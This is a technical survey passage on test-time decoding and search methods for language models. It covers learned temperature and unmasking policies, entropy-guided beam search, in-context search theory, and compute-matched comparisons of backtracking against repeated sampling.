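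When no program can check the answer, someone has to design the reward. Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, trained a policy to set the temperature and nucleus threshold for summaries. Their reward gave half its weight to overlap with a reference summary and the rest to features such as length, repetition and whether the summary ended with punctuation. On book chapters, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model scored 0.277 with the policy, 0.212 at a fixed temperature of 0.3, and 0.147 with greedy decoding.

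Those scores come from the formula that the policy trained on, so they show that it learned to score well on it, which may differ from writing better summaries. With overlap as the only reward, the policy scored 0.169 on scientific articles and the fixed temperature scored 0.170.

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDeco, which adds two small networks to a frozen model. For each token, one predicts the temperature and the other predicts the nucleus threshold. Both learn from correct solutions by maximising the probability of each next token, without any reward.

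Ordinary nucleus sampling blocks this kind of training. A token is either in or out, so a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing and gives the network no direction in which to improve. AutoDeco therefore uses a soft cutoff during training. If c is the total probability of a token and all those ranked above it, and P is the threshold, the token's probability is multiplied by

exp(−30 × max(0, c − P))

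Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9. The first two keep their full weight. The third has c = 1, so it keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of its weight. Raising the threshold slightly now raises that token's probability slightly, and the training loss reflects whether this helps.

Tokens that the model already predicts correctly cause another problem, because the loss on them is lowest at a temperature near zero. Wang and colleagues ignored a large share of these tokens, for example 60%, so the network wouldn't learn to choose a low temperature everywhere.

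Across four models, AutoDeco's average score on competition mathematics was 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than that of sampling at a temperature of 1 with no nucleus cutoff. AutoDeco roughly matched the best fixed settings the researchers could find by tuning on the test questions themselves. Its main benefit is therefore that it saves tuning, though it adds 1–2% to generation time.

The networks trained only on mathematics but also helped with science questions, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points on these tasks for one model, but the four scores they print for it give an average gain of only 1.6 points. The other models gained between 0.8 and 3.4 points.

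Learned settings also change how a person controls the output. Asking an AutoDeco model for low diversity reduced its average temperature by 0.11, and further training made it respond correctly to such requests more than 95% of the time. Asking in words is convenient but less exact than typing in a number. With the decoding adapters, an engineer can log every temperature the adapters set, but Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explained them.

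### Branching when the model is uncertain

A hand-written rule can also adapt to the text. The usual signal is entropy, the average surprisal of the next token, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, propose a form of beam search called EDEN that gives each partial text

max(1, ⌊B × entropy / log V⌋)

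branches, where B is the largest number allowed, V is the number of tokens considered, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose four tokens are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1.39, and B = 5. If the rule considers only the top 20 tokens, log V is 3.00 and the search opens two branches. With a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log V is 11.5 and the search opens just one. The rule needs no training, but somebody still has to choose its scale.

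With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, EDEN did about as well as a beam of three while extending fewer partial texts.

| Test | Beam of three | EDEN | Reduction in extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.5% | 80.5% | 50% |
| MATH-500 | 29.2% | 32.8% | 30% |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.8% | 31.3% | 20% |
| SciBench (science) | 6.9% | 7.4% | 15% |

The differences in accuracy are all within the margins of error. The saving in time may be smaller than the saving in extensions, because uneven branching is harder to run in parallel on a graphics processor. Evans and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how noisy the scores are, that branching more at high entropy finds more probable text than a fixed number of branches does whenever entropy varies, though more probable text isn't always more accurate.

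Entropy was much less useful for choosing temperatures. When Su and colleagues gave their token-level adapter only entropy as input, its accuracy on MATH fell to 72.0%, the same as greedy decoding. The full adapter tended to make low-entropy tokens nearly deterministic, but most of its advantage came from other information in the model's internal state.

### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Zhang and colleagues replace the visit count in the exploration bonus of Monte Carlo tree search with a learned pseudo-count, so that the search doesn't count two wordings of one idea separately. They keep the rest of the selection formula and call the method LPC-MCTS.

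The method uses random coin flips to estimate how familiar an internal state of the model is. Each time the search passes through a state, the program attaches a fresh list of 20 random labels, each +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the labels from the state. Because the labels are random, the network can do no better than predict their average. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. With more visits, the +1s and −1s partly cancel, and the square averages 1/n after n visits, so the reciprocal of that average estimates the number of visits. Similar states get similar predictions, so visits to one wording also count towards another wording with a similar state.

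In one geometry problem, two branches continued the same algebra and had pseudo-counts of 11.8 and 12.5. A third branch used a different theorem and had a pseudo-count of 8.5. With Zhang and colleagues' exploration constant, the bonuses are 1.09, 1.06 and 1.29, so the search favours the third branch.

Branches with the same approach share pseudo-counts, but only weakly. After 16 training updates on one branch, pseudo-counts rose by 5.5% for other branches with the same approach and fell by 3.2% for branches with a different approach.

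Zhang and colleagues used tree search to train the language model and to answer test questions, and compared ordinary counts with pseudo-counts for each use.

| Task and model | Ordinary counts | Pseudo-counts | Gain from changing only the test-time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 32.8% | 3.8 points |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 62.1% | 66.5% | 2.7 points |
| Document search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.6% | 46.8% | 0.6 points |
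| Document search, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | 45.2% | 0.5 points |

The last column compares the two kinds of count on the same trained model. In document search, where the model looks up facts to answer questions, most of the gain came from training. Five of its seven question sets contributed no training data. The search trees for these questions also had fewer distinct branches, so there was less to gain from sharing counts. Pseudo-counts added at most 20% to training time.

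The counting network is frozen at test time, so a branch doesn't become more familiar however often the search visits it on the current problem. Its exploration bonus therefore doesn't shrink with repeated visits, as an ordinary bonus would. The theorem about wasted effort doesn't cover this frozen estimate, because it assumes true counts shared between wordings. A user who needs the search to try every branch eventually would have to add real visit counts.

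### Choosing the order of generation

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, fills in some of them, and repeats. Filling many blanks per step is fast but risky, because the model predicts each one separately. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are about equally likely, filling both blanks together could produce "Los York". These systems never revise a filled blank, so it matters which blanks they fill at each step.

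The standard hand-written rule, from a system called Fast-dLLM, fills every blank where the top token's probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small network to make this choice from the same probabilities, using GRPO with the diffusion model frozen. The reward is

correctness × (1 − steps used / maximum steps)^α

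where a larger α puts more weight on speed. Subtracting a penalty for steps seems simpler, but it failed. Suppose two wrong answers take 10 and 100 of 256 steps. With a subtracted penalty, their rewards are −0.04 and −0.39, so training favours the faster wrong answer. The policy duly learned to fill every blank at once. With multiplication, both wrong answers get zero.

When the model filled its text in blocks of 32 tokens, the learned policy only matched the threshold rule. When all 256 positions were open at once, it beat the hand-written rules, reaching about 50% on GSM8K in 12 steps while they reached at most 30%. With more steps, though, working in blocks was still more accurate.

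The learned policy was also harder to adjust. Values of α from 4 to 10 produced policies that resembled either the one for α = 3 or the one for α = 10. Jazbec and colleagues got smoother control by multiplying the trained policy's probability of filling each blank by a number that the user can change at any time.

Policies trained on one diffusion model, LLaDA, worked nearly as well as the threshold rule on another, Dream. The exception was the fastest policy, which lost its advantage. The policies also worked on texts twice as long. Policies trained on mathematics did worse than the threshold rule on code, especially on HumanEval, and training on code narrowed the gap.

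Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, trained a policy by imitation instead. They recorded runs of the threshold rule and labelled which blanks the policy could safely have filled sooner. Earlier methods labelled any prediction that matched the final text as safe, but 28.7% of these predictions would have led to a state the recorded run never visited. For example, a run might fill blanks A, B and C in that order, with the model initially predicting A and C correctly but B wrongly. Filling C early would change the context in which the model later predicts B, so the new labels mark only A as safe.

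The policy has 856,000 parameters, about 0.01% of the diffusion model's size. On GSM8K, it generated 331 tokens per second while keeping 98% of the accuracy of filling one blank at a time, compared with 232 tokens per second for the threshold rule. Running the policy also takes time, so it has to save about 10% of the diffusion model's steps to break even. Reusing stored computation for the prompt, a common way to speed up generation, made the policy slower than the threshold rule (249 tokens per second against 276), probably because it slightly alters the internal states that the policy takes as input.

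Hand-written rules also did better when the goal was the highest accuracy. On MATH-500, the learned policy never quite reached 98% of the accuracy of decoding one token at a time, even at its most cautious setting, while the threshold rule and an entropy-based rule exceeded 100% by taking more steps. Sakurai and colleagues found that their policy, trained on 256-token mathematics answers, mostly kept its advantage on code of the same length and on mathematics of other lengths, but fell behind both hand-written rules on code of other lengths.

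## When keeping failed attempts in context saves work

Failed attempts from an in-context search take up space, but they can also help the model avoid repeating the same mistakes. How much they help depends on which step the model identifies as the mistake. In the Countdown puzzle with 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, starting with 4 × 8 = 32 leaves 1, 6 and 32, and none of the 48 ways to finish from there reaches 10. If the model rules out only the formula it has just tried, it still has 47 failing formulas left to try, all of which it would avoid by ruling out the first move.

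*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) develops a theory of how many attempts a model needs when it learns from its failures, compared with when it samples each answer independently.

### Blaming a step and avoiding it

The theory starts from a prior, the probability that the base model gives to each solution path before it has tried anything. A path has up to n reasoning steps, with at most W options at each. From any point on a correct path, the model must give a total probability of at least γ to next steps that stay on a correct path.

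After a failed attempt, the model reflects and names one step as wrong. The most useful step to name is the first wrong one, after which no correct solution is reachable. Wolf and colleagues assume that once m earlier attempts have failed in the same way, the model names this step with probability at least p. Otherwise, it names a later step on the failed path.

Each time the model identifies a step as wrong during reflection, it lowers that step's logit by η, which multiplies the step's odds by e^(−η). If a right and a wrong step each start with a probability of 50% and η = 1, the right step's probability rises to 73% after the wrong step has been identified once, and to 95% after three times. The penalty applies only to that step taken from that point, so it doesn't change the probabilities of earlier steps.

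One more assumption rules out loops. A new attempt can start from scratch or resume from any point in the context, except points after a step the model has already marked as the cause of a failure.

The model is supposed to make these updates implicitly, without a separate program, because its next attempt depends on the text of the earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training on records of such a search can teach a model to approximate it. They also show that the penalty is the best possible rule in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, which adds one attempt at a time and leaves out most of what happens in real training. In that version, if the blame is right three times in four, the best η is log 3, so each penalty cuts a step's odds to a third of their previous value.

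Training a model only on records of clean solutions would not teach it to back out of failed attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse a simple model that searches for a path through a graph with dead-end branches. After training only on shortest paths, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the branches, because it has never learned to retreat. After reinforcement learning with a length penalty, the time grows only linearly.

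### How many attempts it takes

Under these assumptions, and with one correct path, the model finds the solution with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of attempts it needs is at most of the order of

nWm + (nW / pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ)

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors.

- The first term covers the attempts before reflection becomes dependable. Every failed attempt leaves the correct path at one particular step, and there are at most nW such steps. Each may have to cause m failures before the model starts to recognise it.
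- The second term covers the penalties. The number of penalties that each wrong step needs grows with log(1/γ)/η, and only a fraction p of reflections may land on the right target.
- The third term is an allowance for bad luck in the reflections.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps with four options each, and the model picks the right option with probability 0.5 every time. Independent sampling succeeds about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries, so it needs about 2.4 million tries for a 90% chance of success. The corresponding nW is only 80, but the other factors make the guaranteed number of attempts much larger. With p = 0.5, η = 1 and m = 1, the proof's constants guarantee the same 90% chance within about 5,500 attempts, which is still about 440 times fewer than independent sampling needs.

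The advantage depends on the length of the problem. With 10 steps instead of 20, the guaranteed maximum is about 2,570 attempts, while independent sampling needs only about 2,360. That maximum is for the worst case, so a real search could need fewer attempts than independent sampling on shorter problems too. However, the theorem doesn't account for the length of the context. At 500 tokens each, 5,500 attempts would fill 2.75 million tokens.

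Wolf and colleagues also simulated the search on random trees with three options per step, using code for both the reflection and the penalty. The number of independent samples grew exponentially with depth, while the number of attempts with penalties grew much more slowly. The results support the mathematics, but the simulation involved no language model.

### Late blame and misplaced praise

The gain disappears if reflection finds errors only in the second half of a solution. In the 20-step problem, after 2¹⁰ = 1,024 failures, the model would be no more likely to choose the right first step than it was at the start. If there are at least two options at each step after a wrong first step, that first step leads to about 1,024 different wrong steps in the second half. Each failed attempt penalises only one of them, and these penalties don't affect the first step.

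Blaming a step slightly too late is less damaging but still adds a lot of work. If the blamed step is at most Δ steps after the first error, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^Δ. With four options per step, this factor is 5 for a delay of one step, 21 for two and 85 for three. The model must also blame a step once it has blamed every option that follows it. Wrongly blaming correct steps adds less work if it is rare. If the model does this at most d times for each correct step, about d extra penalties on each wrong step make up for it.

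The result about late blame depends on how local the penalty is. Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, lowers the average value of every node on a failed path, so repeated late failures also lower the value of the first step. Wolf and colleagues accept that a real model might also update more cleverly than their rule does.

Rewarding steps that look right is risky because it can also make wrong steps more likely. If a right and a wrong step start at 50% each and the model raises the wrong one's logit by 1, the right one's probability falls to 27%. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because a step can be valid without leading to a solution. The arithmetic in 4 × 8 = 32 is correct, but the model has to explore what follows to determine that the move is useless.

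Blaming the right step by mistake would do the same immediate damage as crediting the wrong one, but the mistake would have fewer chances to recur because the model then takes that step less often. Crediting a wrong step makes the model take it more often, which creates more chances to credit it again.

### How well the assumptions hold

To test reflection, Wolf and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct arithmetic chains and linear equation solutions, each with one wrong calculation, and asked it to name the earliest error. The model found the exact step in a meaningful share of cases, but that share dropped quickly as the error moved to later steps.

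Finding a miscalculation is easier than finding the first wrong step in a search, which is what the theory requires. A model can find a miscalculation by rechecking each line, but the first wrong step in a search may be correct arithmetic, such as 4 × 8 = 32. The experiment shows that a small model can sometimes find a miscalculation, but not how often a model can find a wrong step of this kind.

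They also studied two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025. They cut each solution about every 1,000 tokens, had the model answer 100 times from each cut, and recorded how often it was right. In successful solutions, this success rate generally rose towards 100%, with some reversals. This rise is partly unavoidable, because a solution that ends with the right answer will almost always have a high success rate near its end. In failed solutions, the rate stayed low and fluctuated.

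Most changes between one "wait" and the next were small and some were negative, but a few were large improvements. In a separate test that forced the model to answer, reconsider and answer again, the success rate sometimes rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds. These results fit a search that occasionally finds a bad step and moves away from it. They don't show whether the model became less likely to repeat the step it had criticised, which is the theory's main mechanism.

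The assumption about loops does not hold. The table shows the share of failed AIME solutions in which the model went back to a line of reasoning it had already rejected.

| Distilled model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion parameters | 44% | 28% |

Larger models looped less, and nucleus sampling reduced looping at every size. Not every loop caused the failure it appeared in, but Wolf and colleagues regard looping as a major reason search fails.

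### Deleting failed branches

A search can also avoid old mistakes by removing them from the context. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose one such method, the Diligent Learner. The model labels each step, and when it gets stuck, it writes the label of the step to return to. The context for the next attempt then contains only the path from the problem to that step.

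One example is a proof that no positive integers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². The model first compares the sizes of the numbers, gets stuck and returns to the start. It then looks at remainders after division by 2, gets stuck again, and goes back only as far as the choice of divisor. Dividing by 3 works. The model has to learn how far to go back, because a program that always returns to the previous step may have to try everything in a failing approach before leaving it.

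Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua advise against keeping the whole search tree in context. The Diligent Learner trains on single paths, so a context full of old failures would be unlike its training data. They prove that the search makes at most (B − 1)(T − 1) backtracks and fails with probability at most 4δ, where T is the maximum path length and B is log(T/δ)/γ, rounded up.

The next table compares the guarantees for the 20-step problem with a 90% chance of success. It uses the same reflection values as before and sets T to 22 to fit the problem statement and 20 steps.

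| Chance of a right step | Independent samples | Attempts, keeping failures | Backtracks, deleting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 5,500 | 273 |
| 0.001 | Over 10⁶⁰ | 7,600 | 142,000 |

Deleting failures has the better guarantee when right steps are common, but it needs a stronger assumption. In the first row, the model has to return to exactly the right step at least 99.97% of the time, whereas the bound for keeping failures holds even if reflection misses the first error half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the model can often go back too little with only moderate harm. Going back too far has to stay rare, because it throws away correct steps.

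When right steps are rare, deleting failed attempts works much worse than keeping them. The model has no record of which options failed, so it keeps retrying them and needs about 1/γ tries per step. With the failures in context, the number of penalties grows only with log(1/γ).

A middle course is to delete the failed text but keep what the model learned from it. Beresnev and colleagues do this with short notes, in a training method that puts the Diligent Learner's conditions into practice. In Pan and colleagues' method, the messages that parallel threads return serve the same purpose.

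### Why models repeat their earlier answers

In practice, models often make poor use of earlier attempts. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent answers with chains of up to eight answers, in which the model was given either its last solution or all its previous ones. They tested Qwen3 models, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They chose among the independent mathematics answers by majority vote and among the programs by automatic tests.

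Independent sampling did better overall for the same number of solutions. Showing the model only its last solution worked slightly better than showing it all its earlier ones. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix its mistakes, which sometimes made Qwen3 less accurate with each round.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- Selection: independent sampling had the benefit of a vote or tests to choose the final answer. Applying the same selection to the chains narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it, even with a perfect verifier.
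- Context length: long inputs might confuse the model. But when they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the programming problems with a single attempt, compared with 62.2% without the extra text.
- Lack of exploration: this had the most support. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs was 0.877 for independent samples and 0.966 when the model saw all its previous solutions. For Qwen3-14B's mathematics answers, the figures were 0.921 and 0.962.

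In one AIME chain, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions made the same false assumption in nearly the same words, and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735. Models also used fewer thinking tokens when earlier solutions were in context. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 2,000 by the eighth program. The comparison therefore gave both methods the same number of solutions but not the same compute, whereas Qin and colleagues hold compute equal in their experiments on Countdown and Sudoku.

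Gu and colleagues found active induction heads in Qwen3-14B, which are attention heads that look for an earlier passage matching the current text and promote whatever came next in it. The copying pattern appeared whether the earlier answers were right, wrong or mixed. They observed it in maps of the model's attention but didn't test what happened when the heads were switched off. The maps are therefore good evidence that the model attended to its earlier answers, but weaker evidence that these heads caused the repetition.

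With better feedback, which included errors from all the tests, even those normally hidden, the chains caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of reflection, but it doesn't test their theory directly, because the chains dropped or summarised most of the earlier reasoning, along with any reflection on what had gone wrong.

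The problem also appears in more elaborate methods. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested three ways of building on earlier answers with three models on three sets of problems. On average, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor, a group of similar answers that the method was unlikely to leave, within four rounds. An attractor does no harm if its answers are correct. But when two runs on the same question both ended in attractors, 15.4% of the time one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained at least one correct answer.

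Rance and colleagues addressed this by switching between different language models during a run, since one model may find a way out where another is stuck. This made attractors 21.2 percentage points less common. The runs also reached correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent sampling with the same compute, so building on earlier answers can help when something keeps the search from getting stuck.

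For agents, which act by calling tools, a failed attempt left in context can make the next attempt worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with two error rates. If a task needs ten calls and each fails 5% of the time, the first attempt succeeds with probability 60%. If the failed attempt stays in context and raises the error rate per call to 10%, a retry succeeds only 35% of the time. The model assumes this harm and doesn't establish how large it is in practice.

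Clearing the context would restore the 60%, but that doesn't help if the model nearly always makes the same wrong call from the same starting point. In experiments with small models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that deleting a failed call was the worst option for this reason. Keeping the exact call pulled the model back towards it, and telling the model not to repeat it made almost no difference. The paper concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call itself. A short note about what went wrong can do this, as long as it doesn't quote the call.

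## Comparing learned and hand-designed search at equal compute

Gandhi and colleagues' Stream of Search model beat a model trained only on finished solutions, but it also wrote far more text for each puzzle. In a similar comparison at equal compute, Qin and colleagues let the solutions-only model try each puzzle many times, and it beat the search model.

### What a fair comparison has to count

Two searches can generate the same number of tokens and use very different amounts of computation. A transformer passes each new token through its weights, which takes the same work every time. It also compares the token with every earlier one, which takes more work as the text grows. Qin and colleagues estimate the total for N separate texts of T tokens each as

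operations = N × L × (c × T + d × T(T + 1)/2)

The main Countdown model had 17 million parameters, with L = 8 layers and a width of d = 512, meaning that 512 numbers represent each token. Passing one token through one layer's weights takes c operations, or about 2.2 million. Generating 4,096 tokens as one search trace takes 107 billion operations, while generating the same number of tokens as 32 separate answers of 128 tokens takes 74 billion. Repeated sampling can therefore produce 46 answers with the compute used for one search trace.

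The true difference is larger, because attention does two multiplications for each pair of tokens, one to compare them and one to combine their contents, and the formula includes only one. When both are counted, the long trace takes nearly twice as many operations as the 32 answers. The share of compute spent on attention also depends on model size. For a model with dimensions typical of 8 billion parameters, the same formula adds only 4% for attention at 4,096 tokens, but 87% at 81,920 tokens. Counting tokens is a reasonable shortcut for large models with short answers, but a poor one for long reasoning. Neither count measures waiting time, which running in parallel can reduce for separate answers but not for a single trace.

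The compute total also includes evaluator calls. An evaluator as large as the generating model roughly doubles the number of operations if it reads every answer once, while checking a Countdown answer adds almost none.

Training compute is harder to account for, because it is spread over every later use of the model. Suppose reinforcement learning samples 8 answers to each of 10,000 problems, and the trained model then matches a hand-designed search that uses nine times as many tokens. Training generated 80,000 answers, and the model saves about eight answers' worth of tokens on each new problem. The savings in tokens therefore equal the tokens generated in training after 10,000 new problems, or it takes longer to recover the compute if weight updates are also counted.

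A fair comparison also needs the same verifier for learned and hand-designed search. Qin and colleagues checked every sampled Countdown answer exactly and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right. When they took a majority vote instead, accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt, partly because a puzzle often has several correct solutions, which split the vote. Judging repeated sampling by vote would therefore have biased the comparison towards learned search.

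A result at one compute budget can mislead, because a different method may be better at another budget. For example, Yue and colleagues' trained models were ahead with one attempt but behind with hundreds. Anyone judging a comparison therefore needs to see accuracy across the full range of budgets they might use.

### Backtracking against repeated sampling

Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two games. The backtracking models learned from full traces of a depth-first search program and searched in a single stream of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct models learned from the same traces with the wrong turns removed, and sampled many independent answers at temperature 0.7. For Countdown, the direct model trained only on the 285,000 puzzles that the program had solved, so it saw no more solutions than the backtracking model. The test used 200 new puzzles per game.

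The second game was Sudoku, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start. The program that produced the traces ruled out digits with seven techniques that human players use, and guessed when these could rule out no more. It solved 98% of its puzzles, compared with 57% for the Countdown program.

At equal compute, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. In both games, the direct model gained about the same number of points each time its compute doubled, while the backtracking model gained less and less from longer traces. A score near 50% on 200 puzzles has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a small gap at one budget is weak evidence, but the pattern held across budgets and for most model sizes.

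Qin and colleagues tested several explanations for the split result.

On Countdown, the backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program it had learned from. Of the puzzles the direct model could solve, it solved most within ten attempts, including some on which the program made far more mistakes. These counts are not directly comparable, because a failed attempt by the direct model is a whole answer, whereas a mistake in a trace may take only a line or two. Training on traces from a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the backtracking model almost to the level of perfect imitation, but it still didn't overtake the direct model.

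The researchers also shortened the training traces by leaving out the last search step, so the model had to do that step without writing it down. This model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and performed about as well as the direct model at equal compute. Much of the original model's deficit therefore came from writing out work that even a tiny model could do internally.

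Qin and colleagues varied model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters. On Countdown, only the direct models improved with size, which widened their lead over the backtracking models. The backtracking model was already close to the accuracy of its training traces, and a bigger model can only imitate those traces more exactly. On Sudoku, the training traces solved nearly every puzzle, so larger backtracking models had room to improve.

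Repeated sampling can make up for wrong choices much more easily in a shallow search tree than in a deep one. A Countdown solution with four numbers has three moves, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. If each choice is right 90% of the time, a direct answer gets every choice right 73% of the time in Countdown and about 0.2% of the time in Sudoku.

To test this explanation, the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles so that the first had to reach a given intermediate number before the second could begin. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model moved ahead. The researchers also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku. The backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results for smaller models were unclear.

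Joining the puzzles made the search tree deeper, but it also added an intermediate number that the search can check. If an attempt at either half succeeds one time in 20, independent sampling of the whole puzzle needs about 400 attempts on average, while a search that keeps a solved first half needs about 40 attempts at half a puzzle. Backtracking might have no advantage in a deep tree without such checks, which would fit the theory that in-context search helps only when the model finds its errors early.

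### The same models after reinforcement learning

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO on the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With the full 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, up from 51%. The program it had been trained to imitate solved 57%. Imitation had held the model back, and training with a reward made its pattern of mistakes less like the program's.

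After tuning, the direct model improved most on its first attempt, solving just over 40% of the puzzles, more than any hand-written strategy solved with so little compute. The untuned model had already solved each of these puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. The tuned model's answers were less varied, so further samples added little and it lost its advantage at larger budgets. The dispute over pass@k involves the same trade-off between success on the first attempt and success over repeated samples.

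At equal test-time compute, the tuned backtracking model only reached about the accuracy of the untuned direct model, and that comparison doesn't count the compute used for tuning. Given an exact Countdown verifier, training on solutions and sampling repeatedly was the simpler way to reach about the same accuracy. The gains from tuning would matter more on deeper problems, where repeated sampling is weaker, but Qin and colleagues ran the GRPO experiment only on Countdown.

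### Both kinds of search in chess

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind built both kinds of search from one model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, only on text records of board games. Given a chess position, it lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It learned these estimates from the chess program Stockfish. It can also write out the board after a move, and did so correctly for at least 99.6% of test positions, so a search can run without a separate program to apply the rules.

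In external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model to propose moves, score them and update the board. Play became steadily stronger as the number of simulations increased.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. The 286-point Elo gain from 2,000 simulations corresponds to winning about 84% of the available game points against the version without search.

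For internal search, the researchers fine-tuned the model on minimax trees written out as text. Minimax assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many steps to look ahead, and the model writes the whole tree and its chosen move in one output. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further and found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. Playing strength rose with the number of tokens, and the tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The model therefore follows instructions about the size of the search, which is useful for controlling it, but the 99.6% figure does not measure whether the scores in the tree are right.

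The two curves can't show which kind of search is better, for several reasons:

- One curve plots strength against simulations and the other against tokens. Each simulation involves a model call that itself produces many tokens.
- The tested internal searches considered at most four moves per position and looked two steps ahead, which is 4 + 16 = 20 future positions. The external search ran up to 2,000 simulations.
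- In the internal-search experiments, the researchers stopped a game once either side had an advantage worth 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions. The rating therefore doesn't test whether it can finish a won game.
- The rating scale comes from Stockfish's results in fast games, and the models with external search couldn't have played at that speed.
- The internal search required extra training on search trees, and it imitates a different algorithm from the one that the external program runs.

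Plotting internal and external search against operations per move, with the same rule for ending games, would remove most of these differences. The count would also include the extra compute internal search needs as its context grows, whereas each external call can start with a short prompt.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour answers that were already likely, a sampler that favours likely answers should give a similar gain without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea with power sampling, which aims to draw a whole answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α. The main experiments used α = 4.

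Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose a model can open with A, which leads to one answer of probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers of probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, so it chooses A only 31% of the time.

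Nobody can add up p(y)^α over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the target with a standard statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC):

1. Write the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Choose between the old and new versions at random, favouring the one with the higher p^α and correcting for how likely the sampler was to write each.
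4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next 192 tokens.

In total, the rewriting uses about 10 × T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as a single answer of length T. The ratio is 8.84 for the average answer of 679 tokens, rising to 40 at the limit of 3,072 tokens.

The table gives Karan and Du's results for two models on mathematics (MATH-500) and code (HumanEval). The GRPO versions trained only on mathematics.

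| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen model and exceeded it on code. It also kept more variety, with a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1. But lowering the temperature, which needs no extra tokens, provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points that the Qwen model gained on mathematics. Much of power sampling's large lead on code with Phi came from GRPO having made that model worse at code than it was before training.

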